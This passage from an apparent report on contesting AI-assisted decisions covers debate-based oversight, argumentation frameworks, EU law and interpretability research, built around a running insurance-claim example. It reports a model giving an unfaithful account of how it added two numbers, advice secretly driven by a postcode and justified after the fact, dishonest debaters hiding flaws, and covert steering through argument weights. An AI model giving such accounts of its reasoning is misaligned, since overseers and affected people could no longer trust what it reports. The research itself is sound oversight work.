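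The consultant also worried about losing control, because he or she came to understand documents by sorting them by hand. An insurer that gives its claims handlers a finished graph may save time but get less scrutiny from them. These findings come from hour-long guided demonstrations with four people from the researchers' own networks, so they can suggest problems but not show that GroundWork improves decisions. Vink and colleagues also acknowledge that the graph has limited ability to represent claims that hold only under a condition, which are common in insurance policies.

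### Debate as a walk down one branch

In the methods described so far, a person challenges the argument. This gets harder when the argument requires expertise the person lacks. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having a second AI system challenge the first. The two systems give competing answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A judge then decides which system was more truthful and useful, and training rewards the winner.

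The possible statements and replies in a debate form a tree. If each statement has three possible replies and the debate lasts six turns, the tree has 3⁶ = 729 endpoints, too many for a person to examine. The debate itself follows only one branch. At each turn, a debater picks the reply that it expects to weaken the opponent's argument most, and the judge only has to assess the endpoint of that branch.

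Suppose one system argues for paying the tenant and the other argues against it. The first could dispute the pipe, the policy or the mould, and chooses the mould because it is the weakest point in the other's argument. It says mould can form within days. The second replies that this species takes months. The first then cites the laboratory report, which names a fast-growing species in a line the judge can read without knowing anything about mould.

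A weak judge could decide well in this way if lying is harder than exposing a lie. A false answer depends on at least one false supporting statement. If the honest debater can find that statement, the liar has to admit it is false or defend it with another falsehood, until the dispute reaches something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues compared this with results in complexity theory. With one adviser, a judge with limited time can check answers to problems in the class NP, where a correct answer has a short proof. With two debaters who play optimally, the same judge can decide problems in PSPACE, which is believed to be a much larger class. Real debaters are not guaranteed to play optimally.

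In their experiment, two debaters, one honest and one not, chose which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal to the judge, a classifier that saw only those pixels. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. With four, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. This was an easy setting for honesty, though, because a pixel can't be worded misleadingly.

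### When neither side can find the flaw

In 2020, after trials with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the serious problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater presents a long chain of plausible steps with a mistake somewhere. The honest debater is sure the conclusion is false but can't locate the mistake, and perhaps the dishonest debater can't either.

Suppose the system arguing for refusal offers a 100-step calculation of how moisture spread through the wall, and one step is false. If its opponent picks a step at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the error. The opponent could tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct calculation, so the judge has no basis for believing or dismissing the accusation. Checking a single branch of the argument therefore works only if someone knows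 which branch contains the error.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied in 2025 with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose probability it disputes, and the debate continues there. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. If it gives each step of a 100-step calculation a probability of 0.99 and treats the steps as independent, the probability that the whole calculation is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the mistake is can't show which estimate is wrong.

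Tiny doubts about each step could also defeat an honest prover's correct 100-step argument. The guarantee therefore assumes stability, meaning that a true claim must have an argument whose conclusion barely changes when the estimates change slightly. Lowering the estimate for every step of the long chain from 1 to 0.99 lowers the conclusion from 1 to 0.37. If the insurer instead has three independent signs of gradual damage, any two of which would be enough, lowering each from 0.90 to 0.89 lowers the conclusion only from 0.972 to 0.966.

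The result also assumes that the two sides have comparable computing power and that the judge gets the simplest claims right. It is a mathematical result, so it is still unknown how often real disputes have stable arguments. The argument in the insurance file is probably more stable than a long proof, because its evidence comes from several sources.

### How accurate judges are

Most experiments with language and human judges use reading comprehension. The debaters can read a long story, but the judge sees only the passages they quote. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used human debaters and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters, with a judge who heard no arguments as the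 baseline.

| Experiment | Judges | Baseline | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% (no arguments) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 48% (no arguments) | 76% |

These gains are large, but the baseline in Khan and colleagues' work is low because the judges knew almost nothing about the story. Kenton and colleagues tested more kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), and debate beat consultancy in all of them. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. A claims handler can read the tenant's whole file, so the mixed results are more relevant to her than the large gains.

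Rahman and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) came closer to real disputes by asking people to judge claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 10% overall compared with a single adviser, with gains of 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics. Debate may therefore be least helpful to judges who start out most mistaken.

Debate can also make results worse. One team in the 2025 shared task had two models argue over whether a critical question was useful and a third model decide. Calvo Figueras and colleagues report that this did worse than asking one model. The debaters lost track of their positions and tried to assess all ten candidate questions at once.

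The models in these experiments are much less capable than those of 2026, and stronger debaters could be better at exposing errors or at hiding them. The 2026 tests by Han and colleagues, described earlier, used a newer model to judge people's arguments, but nobody had trained those speakers to help a judge find the truth.

Mirsky and colleagues raise a more basic objection to many current systems, which stop the debate after a fixed number of rounds for no principled reason and let a language model acting as judge give an answer without showing which evidence supports it. The insurer could reduce both problems by recording the debate as a graph and ending it when no permitted move remains. The tenant could then see whether the judge had rejected U or overlooked it.

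### Defending a reason that the model never used

Khan and colleagues assigned each debater in their experiments an answer to defend. A model told to argue for refusal will look for the best case for refusal, as a lawyer would. Its arguments can be excellent and still be no evidence of why another model, or the same model on another day, advised refusing.

In the earlier example, the postcode determined the insurer's advice even though S was a sound justification. Even if the model answered every question about the mould correctly, cited the surveyor's report and won the debate, the postcode would still determine the advice in the next case.

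Each time a handler promotes a better warrant in a system like GroundWork, the argument for the decision may improve, but the graph becomes an even less accurate record of what the model did when it gave its advice.

Good critical questions may not uncover the postcode either. The most important question the tenant could ask is "Would you have refused the same claim from another street?", but an annotator following the shared task's guidelines would probably mark it invalid because it introduces a concept that S doesn't contain. The question is about the model rather than the argument, and the model's reply would only be more text. The insurer has to answer it by running the file with a different postcode, as in the tests of the previous section.

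## Correcting the system after a challenge succeeds

If the insurer accepts one of the tenant's objections, someone has to change the argument structure, and the type of change affects both the tenant's result and later claims. The table starts from the graph with only S and A. DF-QuAD gives refusal a score of 0.60 on this graph, and the insurer refuses a claim when that score is 0.5 or above.

| What changes | Example | New score for refusal |
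|---|---|---|
| A base score | S drops from 0.8 to 0.5 because the photograph is blurred | 0.45 |
| An argument | The tenant adds U, with a base score of 0.5 | 0.40 |
| A link | The weight of the link from S to refusal drops from 1 to 0.5 | 0.40 |
| A fact about the case | The patch is soot, so S no longer applies | 0.20 |
| A general rule | The insurer applies U to every file with fast-growing mould | 0.40, and other files change too |

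A system is locally contestable if a challenge can correct the case in dispute, and globally contestable if the correction also applies to later cases. Changing a general rule is a global correction. The other changes help only this tenant unless the insurer copies them to other files.

### What the contestability properties guarantee

Freedman and colleagues define two properties that a formula needs if people are to contest its results. Both use the earlier distinction between pro and con arguments. An argument is pro a decision if its path to the decision contains an even number of attacks, and con if the number is odd. For refusal, U is con and the reply to U from the expert on damp is pro.

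Let Q be the original graph, Q′ the changed graph and α* the claim being decided. Let τ(β) be the base score of an argument β, and σ(α*) the final strength of the claim.

- **Base score contestability.** Q′ differs from Q only in that β has a higher base score, so τ′(β) > τ(β). If β is pro, then σ_Q′(α*) ≥ σ_Q(α*). If β is con, then σ_Q′(α*) ≤ σ_Q(α*).
- **Argument relation contestability.** Q′ is Q with one new argument β, which attacks or supports an existing argument. The same two inequalities hold.

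Strengthening or adding an argument never moves the result against that argument's side. Freedman and colleagues prove both properties for DF-QuAD on trees of any size. They do this by following the change along the path to the decision. An increase stays an increase when it passes through a support and becomes a decrease through an attack. Adding an argument has the same effect as raising its base score from 0.

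The inequalities allow a successful challenge to leave the result unchanged. Suppose the claim is "the insurer should pay", with a base score of 0.5. A supports it at 0.6, S attacks it at the maximum strength of 1, and a moisture reading attacks it at 0.7. The combined attack is 1 − (1 − 1) × (1 − 0.7) = 1, so payment scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The tenant then proves that the moisture meter was faulty, and the insurer cuts the reading's strength to 0.1. The combined attack is still 1, so payment still scores 0.3.

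Quadratic energy does better here, raising payment from 0.23 to 0.40. Freedman and colleagues state stricter versions of both properties for it, which require the result to change unless the claim already has a strength of 1. Even these need a further condition, because under either formula an unattacked argument with a base score of 1 already has the maximum strength, so adding a supporter to it doesn't change the decision.

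Keeping every base score strictly between 0 and 1 removes these dead spots from DF-QuAD as well, but the effect of a challenge can still be small. If S scores 0.99 instead of 1, discrediting the moisture meter raises the score for payment by 0.003. None of the properties guarantees that a sound objection will move the result across the threshold.

Correcting an argument's score can change the verdict if the correction is large enough. In one example from Freedman and colleagues, an ArgLLM wrongly classified a claim as false, with an attacking argument scored at 0.9. A user noticed that this argument's reasoning was fallacious and lowered its score to 0.5, which changed the verdict to true. With a neutral root and one argument on each side, this change reverses the verdict only if the supporting argument scores above 0.5 and no higher than 0.9. If the supporting argument had scored 0.4, the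 claim would have stayed false even though the user was right about the fallacy. In a second example, adding a supporting argument changed a verdict from false to true.

The formula gives the same result whether or not the user is right. If the attacker had been sound, lowering it to 0.5 would have made a correct verdict wrong.

### Starting from the result someone wants

In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) present an algorithm that works backwards from the strength the user wants the decision to have and finds link weights that produce it. They published a peer-reviewed version, *Contestability in Edge-Weighted Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, in 2026.

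The algorithm works in small steps:

1. It increases one link weight by 0.00001, recalculates the decision's strength and divides the change in strength by 0.00001. The result is that link's gradient.
2. It does the same for every other link.
3. It changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, in the direction that brings the decision closer to the target, and keeps all the weights between 0 and 1.
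4. It repeats these steps until the decision is within 0.01 of the target or it has done 1,000 rounds.

Some target strengths cannot be reached by any choice of weights. The highest attainable strength comes from setting all support links to 1 and all attack links to 0. The lowest comes from cutting off the decision's supporters, giving its attackers full weight and making those attackers as strong as possible. Yin and colleagues prove that every value in between is attainable. In their example, a film scores 0.827 and a user wants it to score 0.3, which seems to be unattainable by this test. Removing the link from the film's stronger supporter, its acting, lowers the score only to 0.802, and the other links have even less effect. On the published figures, no choice of weights would bring the score below about 0.77.

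Changing the link weights can move the score much further in the tenant's file. With S at 0.8, A at 0.6 and U at 0.5, refusal scores 0.40 when all the links have full weight, so she wins. But other weights can put the score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. The gradients are 0.2 for the link from S to refusal, −0.3 for the link from A to refusal and −0.2 for the link from U to S. If the insurer sets a target of 0.5, the algorithm lowers the second and third weights, because the first is already at its maximum. When the link from A reaches about 0.77 and the link from U about 0.85, refusal scores 0.5 and the insurer can refuse, although nobody has found a new fact or answered an argument.

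Other weights give the same score. The insurer could lower only the link from A, to 0.67, which would mean that a report of a burst pipe is weaker evidence than the insurer had assumed. Or it could lower only the link from U, to 0.5, which would mean that fast-growing mould undermines S less. These are different claims about the world, and the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them.

Whether such a change is a correction depends on what the weights represent. Yin and colleagues designed the method mainly for recommender systems, where a weight records how much a user cares about acting or writing. Her dislike of a recommendation is evidence that the system has her preferences wrong. But how well mould indicates an old leak doesn't depend on what the tenant or the insurer would like, so the result the tenant wants is not evidence about the weights.

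One can test a weight by asking for a reason that doesn't mention the outcome, then asking whether the same weight should apply to other files. "The link has to be 0.85 for us to refuse" fails because it mentions the outcome. "The laboratory identified a slow-growing species" passes, but the insurer should enter it as an argument against U, where the tenant can answer it, instead of hiding it in a weight.

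Yin and colleagues tested the algorithm on random graphs, 100 for each setting, with the target strength set halfway between the lowest and highest attainable. It reached the target every time. In graphs shaped like recommender systems, with 10 to 100 arguments, it took under 1.5 seconds on average and never needed more than four attempts. In graphs shaped like small neural networks, with up to 904 links, the longest average time was 12.5 seconds. No one judged whether the new weights made sense, so the experiments show only that the search is fast and reliable on these graphs.

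The 2025 version suggests a harder problem for future work, in which one set of weights has to produce the right results for several cases at once. That would model correction better, because an insurer that had to keep its undisputed decisions while changing the tenant's would have much less freedom to choose convenient weights.

### Correcting general arguments in ArgEval

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* presents ArgEval, a system that reuses the same arguments for every case so that corrections carry over. The paper calls a method globally contestable if people can inspect the mechanism behind its decisions, and if contesting one case can lead to changes in that mechanism that improve its decisions in other cases of the same kind.

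They tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model read 67 passages from four clinical guidelines and listed 179 treatments. The researchers kept the nine single treatments that at least three of the guidelines mentioned, including surgery, the chemotherapy drug temozolomide and two doses of radiotherapy.

The model then wrote a general QBAF for each treatment, in which every argument has a base score and a condition. One argument against surgery, for example, applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on the Karnofsky scale, which measures how well a patient can manage daily activities. The model also translated the conditions into a format a program can check.

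When a new patient arrives, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the description. A program then deletes every argument whose condition the patient doesn't meet, along with any arguments attached to it. DF-QuAD scores the treatment using the arguments that remain. An insurer could similarly build a general graph for refusals. U would apply whenever a file showed fast-growing mould, so the tenant's neighbour wouldn't have to think of the argument.

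The researchers created 360 hypothetical patients by combining four ages, three results of a genetic test on the tumour, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and two sexes. Each patient had a label of "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended" for each of nine treatments, giving 3,240 labels in total. The researchers compared ArgEval with a plain language model that read the guideline passages and scored each treatment directly, and with an adapted ArgLLM that built a new tree for each combination of patient and treatment.

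The table shows results for the model gpt-oss-20b. The label match rate is the share of scores that fall in the range for their label, and the ranking score is 1 when the treatments are in the right order.

| Method | Label match rate | Ranking score | Tokens read / written (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.8775 | 0.9578 | 17.0 / 6.6 |
| Adapted ArgLLM, version with the most matches | 0.8676 | 0.9629 | 80.4 / 19.9 |
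| ArgEval before correction | 0.8009 | 0.9654 | 1.2 / 0.6 |
| ArgEval after correction | 0.8784 | 0.9775 | Not reported |

The clearest result is that ArgEval needs less computation. It generated less than a tenth as many tokens as the plain model because it builds its arguments once and then only extracts facts from each description. This comparison excludes the initial listing of treatments, which all three methods shared.

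Accuracy was much less consistent. The researchers tested eight versions of ArgEval with each of two language models. The match rate ranged from 0.44 to 0.85 with gpt-oss-20b and from 0.63 to 0.88 with Qwen3-30B. The best Qwen version reached 0.8818 without any correction, compared with 0.8630 for the plain Qwen model, but a hospital would need labelled cases to know which version to choose. Letting the model estimate the root score lowered the match rate in all eight comparisons, although it usually helped in the original ArgLLM. This is probably because ArgEval sets the root score before it receives the patient's details, and a treatment that is good in general may be wrong for a particular person.

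### What one patient's case changed

For the correction, the researchers deliberately chose a version of ArgEval with middling accuracy and looked at its output for one patient. It had correctly recommended the lower dose of radiotherapy, but it had also ranked two unsuitable treatments, the higher dose and surgery, above temozolomide.

The graph for the higher dose contained the right objection, that older patients usually do better on the lower dose, but four supporting arguments outweighed it. The researchers raised the base scores of the attacking arguments and lowered those of the supporting ones until the treatment scored just under 0.5. The graph for surgery also contained the right objections, but the model extracting the facts had failed to identify that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. The researchers clarified the descriptions of two of the facts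 it had to extract.

These changes fixed all the recommendations for that patient and raised the match rate across all 360 patients from 0.8009 to 0.8784, or about 251 more matching labels out of 3,240. This shows that correcting a shared graph for one case can improve results for others. However, the corrected version matched only about three more labels than the plain model, which had a match rate of 0.8775.

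The change for surgery has a medical reason that applies to every patient with a tumour in the thalamus. But the change for radiotherapy looks more like Yin and colleagues' method, since the researchers knew which result they wanted and adjusted the scores until they got it. Their reason for favouring the lower dose may be sound, but it doesn't determine how much to change each score.

The invented patients are so alike that correcting the system for one was bound to affect its results for others. A third of them have a tumour in the thalamus, and half are aged 75 or 85. Sex was included as an irrelevant detail, so the 360 patients have just 180 distinct medical profiles, each shared by one man and one woman. The researchers measured the improvement on these same 360 patients, including the one whose case they had corrected. Real patients differ in many more ways, so a correction for one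 may help fewer of the others or may harm some of them.

The labels also favour this kind of system. The researchers produced them using rules that an oncologist reviewed and helped to write. ArgEval also applies rules to a few facts about each patient, so it can come close to the labels by recovering those rules. Matching the labels doesn't show that ArgEval would agree with a group of doctors about a real patient, or choose the treatment that works best.

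The match rate is also lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended" and 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended". If those ranges include their endpoints, a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match every label. The ranking score, which is a useful check on this leniency, also improved.

No doctor used the system, which is the largest gap. The researchers knew the right answers, understood the graph and could see which numbers to change. A busy clinician might not notice that the error was in how a fact was described, and might lower the score of a sound argument instead. In a shared graph, that mistake would affect later patients just as the correction did. The researchers leave user studies to future work.

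An insurer could limit the damage by applying the tenant's correction to her own file at once, then rerunning closed files with the proposed general rule and having a person review every decision that changes. If someone entered U without its condition about fast-growing species, the rerun would show refusals weakening even in files where a laboratory had found mould that takes months to grow.

### False and repeated objections

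Argument relation contestability gives a tenant who cares only about winning no reason to stop adding objections, because an objection that counts against refusal can never raise the refusal score. In the graph with S and A, refusal scores 0.60. If she describes the burst pipe again in different words, and the system enters this as a second argument at 0.6, refusal drops to 0.48 and she wins. Two irrelevant objections that the model scores at only 0.3 each would also be enough, lowering refusal to 0.498.

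The insurer can manipulate the result more easily because it controls the weights, the formula and the general rules. In their 2026 version, Yin and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to steer outcomes covertly, and they call for ways to track and expose changes to the weights. An append-only record like TRACE would do part of this, as long as the tenant can see the weights from before and after each change. Neither Yin and colleagues nor the ArgEval researchers tested their systems against a dishonest challenger.

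Repeated objections are easier to handle than false ones, because translating objections into rules, as suggested earlier, exposes the copies. Catching false objections requires evidence. ArgEval records which guideline passages mention each treatment, and an insurer could similarly ask for a source for every factual claim. Someone would still need to check the sources, because a forged plumber's invoice would otherwise pass.

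Strict entry requirements would also shut out honest people. The tenant may be right about the mould but unable to pay for a laboratory test. It would be fairer to admit her objection with a modest base score, set by someone other than the two parties, and have the insurer investigate if it could change the result. A change to the general rules needs stronger evidence, because a false argument in the shared graph affects every file that meets its condition, while one that wins a single case costs the insurer one payment.

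### What European law gives the tenant

If the tenant lives in the European Union, her main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or her consent permits such a decision, she can express her point of view, contest the result and have a person intervene. Article 22 may not apply if a claims handler genuinely weighs the model's advice before deciding. But the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it.

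Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court added that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be sufficient.

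Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. For insurance, the annex lists only risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, so a decision on a water damage claim seems to fall outside the right.

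Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has since delayed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so anyone relying on it would need to check whether the amended text delays it too.

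An argument record could supply much of what these provisions require, but probably not all of it. If the solver computed the decision from S, A and U, the record shows the principles applied from that point on, in language the tenant can follow. If S was written afterwards to justify a refusal based on the postcode, the record doesn't describe the procedure actually applied. The insurer would do better to add the result of rerunning her file with a different postcode. For Article 86, it would also have to explain whether the model's output was a recommendation or the final decision, and who approved the outcome. Recalculating the graph after she objects doesn't replace the human intervention that Article 22 requires. Both articles concern the person affected by a particular decision, and neither requires an insurer that loses to the tenant to change the rule it will apply to her neighbour.

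## Parts of a model's reasoning that resist being written as an argument

Suppose the insurer hides nothing. It reruns the tenant's file with other postcodes, publishes every score and keeps the whole reasoning trace. The record may still lack part of what produced the advice, because nobody can state that part as a claim or as a link between claims. A checker has to distinguish several kinds of missing parts, since only some become ordinary claims once somebody finds them.

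### Judgements from many small cues

When the model classifies the damage in the tenant's photograph as old, it may be relying on hundreds of slight differences in colour and texture, none of which would persuade anyone alone. Suppose 200 such cues each add 0.02 to the total for "old" in the logistic formula used earlier for neurons, and the bias is −2. The total is then 2 and the strength is 0.881. Removing one cue lowers the strength to 0.879, and removing 100 lowers it to 0.5.

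A checker can recognise this kind of judgement because editing one or two details doesn't change the verdict, but blurring the whole surface does. When two reasons are each sufficient, as the mould and the postcode were in an earlier example, a small set of edits is enough to change the verdict. An analyst could still draw a graph with 200 supporting arguments, but if the tenant refuted 20 of them, the verdict's strength would only fall to 0.83.

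The insurer can enter a single claim supported by the model's track record, for instance that the model correctly dated nine in ten photographs of walls whose history surveyors knew. The tenant can dispute that claim by asking whether those walls were like hers.

When a step in a model's reasoning has many inputs, a few of them may matter much more than the rest. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a follow-up question about a pregnant patient with pain and high blood pressure. Her details activated an internal representation of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The pregnancy contributed most, followed by the blood pressure, and the other symptoms contributed weakly, so a list of two reasons would be a fair summary of that step.

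### Recognition and recall

The model has to recognise the dark patch as mould before it can argue about gradual damage. It may do so without any intermediate claim, just as a person who recognises a neighbour doesn't first conclude anything about the distance between her eyes. If a checker asks for the reason, the model may answer that the patch looks like mould, which only restates the claim. Or it may cite a furry texture, but still identify the patch as mould after the checker edits the texture away. Either response is evidence that the model used no intermediate claim, but it isn't conclusive, because the model could have left out a further reason.

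Recalling a fact is similar. If the model recalls that this policy excludes gradual damage, there are no premises to write down, but the insurer can attach the clause. The clause doesn't describe how the model reached its claim, but it gives the tenant something better to check than the model's memory.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Some answers come from several calculations that run side by side. Lindsey and colleagues studied these with attribution graphs, which show the intermediate steps a model takes on one prompt. The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, and works as follows:

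1. A single neuron in a language model usually does several unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore train a replacement model in which 30 million "features" do the work of the neurons. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6.
2. For the prompt they want to study, they copy the original model's attention patterns and add error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
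3. They calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the others and the output. The features become the nodes of the graph and the influences become its links.
4. They delete the weak nodes and links, and group related features by hand.
5. They suppress or swap features in the original model to test whether it behaves as the graph predicts.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has two main paths. One path approximates the sum, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other path deals only with the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate, in effect, an entry in a memorised addition table, which gives a sum ending in 5. Together the paths produce 95.

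When the researchers then asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but neither path uses it. The researchers traced how the model produced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before. In their view, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while a different process shaped the circuits that add.

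The model's explanation correctly justifies the answer, since anyone can follow it and confirm that the sum is 95, but it doesn't accurately report how the model got there. The model had answered in one word, so the answer couldn't have depended on written working. If the model had first written out the ones, the carry and the tens, it could have used that text in the calculation, and its explanation might have been more accurate.

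### Why the links are causes

The two paths form an argument only if the reader supplies one: the sum is near 92 and ends in 5, so it must be 95, the nearest number that fits both. A reason counts in favour of a claim, and someone can object that it is false or irrelevant. A link in an attribution graph means only that activity in one feature raises or lowers activity in another, and no fact about arithmetic could refute that.

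The same addition-table feature also became active when the model was about to write the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. The swap shows that the feature helped cause the predicted date, but it gives no reason to think that the volume came out in 1998.

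Other links are even less like reasons. When a model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for his name raise the probability of "basketball", but so does a general path set off by the word "sport", which is no evidence about Jordan. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another runs straight from Dallas to Austin. A late feature also lowers the probability of "Austin" just when the model is likely to write it. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate confidence. Translating the links into supports and attacks, as researchers have done with the neurons of small networks, would turn that feature into an objection to Austin being the capital.

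A checker can recognise parallel calculations by interfering with one of them. If only part of the answer changes, as when 1995 became 1998, something else was producing the rest. Some parallel paths can be written as an argument. For example, an argument graph can show the mould and the postcode as two supports for the same refusal. Paths like the one from "sport" resist this because they push the model towards an output without bearing on whether it is true.

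Lindsey and colleagues found several paths at work in almost every prompt they examined. They say that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the graphs for those prompts capture a small fraction of what the model does. An insurer couldn't get a complete causal account of the tenant's refusal this way, let alone a complete argument.

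### Steps that never reach the page

A Redwood Research blog post includes the question "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" Answering it takes two steps, recalling that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. If a model answers "radon" at once, it either worked out the 86 internally or had memorised a shortcut.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts that no other text could contain, in order to rule out shortcuts. The models failed to combine two invented facts without written reasoning, but could succeed when one of the facts was real. Redwood Research found that Claude Opus 4, also without written reasoning, correctly answered 31% of two-step questions about real facts and 7% of three-step questions. The newer Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% and 34%. Shortcuts could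 explain some of these correct answers, though they are less likely to work on three-step questions.

Researchers disagree about whether filler, such as a row of dots, helps a model do this silent work. Filler adds no content but gives the model more computation before it answers. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that filler had practically no effect across its benchmarks, while repeating the question helped GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models a little. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on three artificial tasks and found gains from filler of up to 13 percentage points, depending on the model and the filler. The tasks probably account for much of the difference, so neither result shows whether filler would help with insurance files.

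The insurer can find out by running its files with the normal trace, with no trace and with filler of the same length. If the verdicts hardly change, the model doesn't need the written steps to reach them, and some steps may be happening internally. It may still be possible to write these hidden steps as an argument. The text that Claude 3.5 Haiku read never said "The patient probably has pre-eclampsia", but that step can be written as a claim. When the researchers suppressed the model's features for pre-eclampsia, its preferred question changed from one about visual disturbances to one about loss of appetite, which suits a different diagnosis.

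### What a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on how much of a model's internal activity could become claims in this way. Gurnee and colleagues looked inside Claude models for representations that a model is ready to put into words.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in activity at one layer would affect the activity at the final layer, at the same word or a later one. It averages the effect over 1,000 texts:

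J = average of ∂(activity at the final layer) / ∂(activity at this layer)

The model already has a fixed table that converts activity at the final layer into a score for each word. Combining J with this table gives each word a direction, a pattern of activity that tends to make the model produce that word at some point. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one text. About 25 of these directions are clearly active at any moment, and Gurnee and colleagues call the activity they make up the J-space.

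The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity, but it has a large effect on reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents "spider" without writing it. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the expected new answer for 70% of 50 two-step prompts. In a related test, they found a representation of the middle step by other means and split it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the concept's J-space activity at its original values.

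Other tasks don't use the J-space at all. When the model reads a passage in Spanish, it represents "Spanish" in the J-space whatever it has to do next. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there and asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Suppressing the strongest J-space directions reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions.

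Variance measures the amount of activity, so the 90% figure does not mean that 90% of the model's reasoning is beyond words. Much of the activity outside the J-space concerns grammar and other routine matters that no tenant would dispute. The lens also covers only concepts with a single-token name, so it may miss some that need a phrase. Even so, simple classification seems to work without the J-space, and a model that sorts claims files into "pay" and "refuse" in one pass could be doing something similar. If so, it might reach its answer without using a concept of gradual damage that anyone could write down.

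An experiment on line lengths shows that a model can use the same information by one route when it performs a task and by another when it answers a question. When the model continued a text with lines of about 46 characters, it broke the line in roughly the right place, and no number appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Changing those numbers changed the answer to "65", but the same change in the continuation task didn't move the line break. Likewise, asking the insurer's model whether the postcode mattered may lead it to put the postcode into words for the first time. Its reply then comes from a calculation that the question set off, which may differ from the one that produced the refusal.

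The J-space also does not provide a complete argument. Gurnee and colleagues note that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" gives the concepts without showing how they fit together. An analyst would still have to supply the links.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses to the paper that Anthropic invited. In one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports replicating the paper's core claims on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He finds the evidence for some working memory of this kind overwhelming, but he doubts some of the finer details and thinks the lens only approximates that memory.

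### Which considerations come up at all

The model that wrote S but omitted U gave no reason for the omission. If it had rejected U because this species of mould grows slowly, that would be an argument the tenant could answer. If U never came up, there is no argument to record. The insurer also could not list everything else the model failed to consider, because the list would be endless.

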